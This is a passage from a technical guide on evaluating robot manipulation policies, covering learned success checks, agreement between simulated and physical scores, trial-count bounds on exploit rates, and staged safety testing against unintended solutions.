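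Scripted checks use sensors chosen for one task, such as a switch behind a drawer or a camera that tracks a printed marker on a block. They are consistent and fast, but they test only what the sensor measures. For example, a microphone could check a bell-ringing task, but an arm that bumped the table hard enough to ring the bell would pass without touching the bell's button.

A learned model can replace the special sensor. The goal classifiers described earlier are one kind, and newer models score whole videos. *CriticHack* (2026) tested such models on a drawer task in simulation, where the true outcome is known. Policies trained on scores from Robometer, a video reward model, succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Policies trained on the simulator's record of task completion improved without more wrong-object failures. Robometer's published training recipe ends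 an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success is high enough. This test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of true successes.

These rates would make the test almost useless for measuring the starting policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. If the same rates applied to that policy, the test would accept about 12.6 true successes and 12.5 wrong-object failures in every 100 attempts. Scoring a physical robot with this test would give a plausible success rate of at least 25%, but about half of the attempts counted as successes would involve the wrong object.

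People make fewer mistakes of this kind if they know the task and can see the whole scene. They often score attempts by a rubric, with points for stages such as reaching, grasping and placing. This gives more information than a pass or fail, but the total can mislead. A policy that always earns three of four points but never finishes the task averages 75%, while one that finishes 60% of its attempts and earns nothing in the rest averages 60%. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may also score unclear cases in its favor.

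Blind comparison deals with that bias. In RoboArena, which Wan and colleagues describe, people compare two policies' behaviour under double-blind conditions, and the project combines their preferences into a ranking. The policies are fixed during the test, so they can't adapt to the evaluators' preferences. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough. If both policies shove the table, the evaluator may prefer the one that does it more smoothly. Evaluators would need instructions to count moving the table against a policy.

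### Comparing simulated and physical scores

Physical trials are slow, so researchers want to know when simulated scores can replace them. SIMPLER (2024) tested this with simulated scenes that closely reproduce physical set-ups, and later studies have adopted one of its measures.

The most common measure of agreement between simulated and physical success rates is the Pearson correlation, $r$, which is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising straight line. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports $r = 0.91$ for four kinds of policy on three tasks. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model as the simulator and compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions correctly but predicted success rates below the real ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*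 (2026), another learned simulator gave scores slightly above the real ones.

Correlation does not detect such constant errors. If every simulated score is exactly 30 points too high, $r$ is still 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one.

A high correlation can also hide wrong rankings, as *SimFoundry* (2026) points out. In this illustrative example, the simulation picks the wrong policy on both tasks:

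| Task and policy | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, policy A | 90% | 80% |
| Easy task, policy B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, policy A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, policy B | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.96, because the easy task is easy in both settings. The measure from SIMPLER, mean maximum rank violation, looks for wrong rankings directly. For $N$ policies with physical success rates $R_i$, it is

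$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if simulation and reality rank policies $i$ and $j$ differently and 0 otherwise. Confusing two nearly equal policies adds little, while confusing a good one with a bad one adds a lot. A plain rank correlation doesn't make this distinction, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). On each task in the example above, MMRV is 0.1.

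One policy that exploits the simulator can raise MMRV sharply. Suppose three policies that don't exploit it score 35%, 45% and 55% in simulation and 30%, 40% and 50% on hardware. A fourth relies on parts overlapping in the simulator and scores 95% in simulation and 20% on hardware. Adding the fourth policy raises MMRV from 0 to 0.225 and lowers $r$ from 1 to about −0.5.

The reverse inference is much weaker, because a gap between the two scores has many possible causes and a loophole may leave no gap at all. The figures below are illustrative:

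| What the policy does | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block properly | 90% | 85% |
| Shoves a table that also moves in reality | 90% | 85% |
| Bounces the block off a simulated overlap | 90% | 10% |
| Pushes properly, but the real camera is in a different place | 90% | 10% |

A designer can tell the cases in the first two rows apart only by using recordings and measurements. The designer could tell the last two apart by moving the camera to its simulated position and running the trials again.

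Matching the scenes is difficult. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that a full comparison would mean rebuilding the exact objects, textures and camera positions of many recorded scenes. The paper reports doing this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two models succeeded in both settings, and a third, Octo, failed in both because it couldn't grasp the carrot.

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing how often policies use unwanted means in simulation and on hardware. Each of its household tasks has a goal and a separate set of safety rules, such as not knocking anything over. In simulation, a program checks the rules at every step. The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful attempts, depending on the policy.

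Tests on a physical Franka arm covered three policies and two kinds of task, retrieving an object from clutter and opening a drawer, with 12 matched conditions and 30 attempts in each setting. The correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without breaking a rule, but 0.09 for the rate of rule-breaking. Still, one policy showed the same rule-breaking behaviour in simulation and on the real arm, knocking over an object and then opening the drawer.

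If this pattern holds more widely, a simulator can predict which policy will succeed without reliably predicting how often a policy will succeed in the wrong way. The evidence is limited. If the 12 conditions are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. No policy broke a rule in the clutter tasks in the main simulated tests, so the researchers may have learned little from those conditions about differences in rule-breaking. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the operator scored the physical tests by eye.

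### How many trials are enough

Suppose someone watches 50 physical trials and sees no exploit. If the true rate of exploits is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

The tests found no use of the exploit, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day would use the exploit about 58 times a day.

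| Trials without an exploit | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than a few dozen trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of observed events. Its usual two-sided form gives a slightly higher upper limit, 7.1% for no exploits in 50 trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rates.

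An evaluator can use only the successful attempts to estimate what share of a policy's successes come from an exploit, so the usable sample may be much smaller than the number of trials. In the Pick Bottle test, the tuned model succeeded in 7 of 50 trials. Even if all seven were proper grasps, up to 35% of its successes in the long run could involve some other method. For Stack Bowls, with 35 successes, the same limit would be 8%.

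These limits apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Fifty attempts on a clear table provide little evidence about a cluttered one, where a policy might push other objects aside. The limits also hold only if the evaluator would recognise the exploit. If the only record is a camera view that hides the gap between hand and object, more trials won't help. Logging the table's position and the contact forces in every trial usually takes less work than running hundreds more.

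### Limiting damage during the tests

An unintended solution can break something before anyone recognises it, so it makes sense to test in stages. The designer can first replay the policy's simulated attempts and look for forces or speeds that exceed the real arm's limits. The real arm can then run with nothing on the table, next with soft or cheap objects at low speed, and finally with the real objects at full speed.

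Low speed makes collisions much less forceful because the stopping force grows with the square of the speed. In the illustrative collision above, cutting the speed from 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s reduces the force from 750 N to 7.5 N. But slow trials can hide exploits. An arm that jerks the table out from under a block needs high acceleration, and at low speed the block moves with the table. The simulated arm that forced its disabled gripper open also relied on a fast sweep. So the designer needs to check the recordings again each time the speed goes up.

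A force limit can protect the robot and also reveal when it moves the table instead of the block. Pushing a 100 g block across a table takes about 0.5 N with a friction coefficient of 0.5, while sliding a 20 kg table takes 78 N. A 20 N limit would therefore stop the robot from sliding the table without interfering with the intended push. If the table weighed only 2 kg, sliding it would take 8 N, which is below the limit. Lowering the limit to 5 N would prevent this, but harmless bumps would then also stop the robot.

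A person with a stop button can recognise dangers that no one wrote down, but reacts slowly. If the person takes 0.4 seconds to react, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels 40 cm before they respond. At the same speed, an automatic limit that checks the force 1,000 times a second reacts within about a millimetre of movement, although the arm then needs some distance to brake. The person is more useful for stopping a slow mistake, such as a table creeping towards the edge of a platform.

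Some systems combine stopping with training. Wan and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, in which an operator takes over during real-world training and the policy learns from the corrections. It reached almost perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. Another system, ThriftyDAgger, brings in a human when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a budget for human effort. This depends on the system detecting that something is wrong, but the situation may be entirely familiar to a policy that has practised an exploit thousands of times.

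Wan and colleagues also describe programs that check, before the robot moves, whether it would hit an obstacle in any position it could reach. For a pushing task, the designer has to decide what counts as an obstacle. The arm must be allowed to touch the block, but the designer can list the table's edge and legs as obstacles, which would also block the easiest ways to shove the table.

A robot may complete a test without accidents only because it did nothing. In the simulated tests by Peng and colleagues, policies without fine-tuning broke no safety rule in 78–83% of attempts. In half to four-fifths of those attempts, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task. When it touched one, it broke a rule 30–54% of the time. Evaluators should therefore calculate the accident rate using only attempts with such contact before moving on to tests with faster motion or more fragile objects.

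The results also have to include trials that the operator stopped. If a robot succeeds in 36 of 50 trials and the operator stops another 10, its success rate is 72%. Leaving out the stopped trials would raise the rate to 90% and omit the trials most likely to contain dangerous behaviour.

During training on hardware, a policy can exploit the force-limit stop. With the standard FetchPush reward, the arm loses 1 point for every decision until the block reaches the target. An arm that fails for 100 decisions scores −100, but one that triggers the force limit after 20 decisions scores −20 if the attempt ends there. The policy would learn to hit the table as soon as possible. Deducting the points for the remaining 80 decisions removes that advantage, and an extra penalty makes triggering the stop worse than an ordinary failure.
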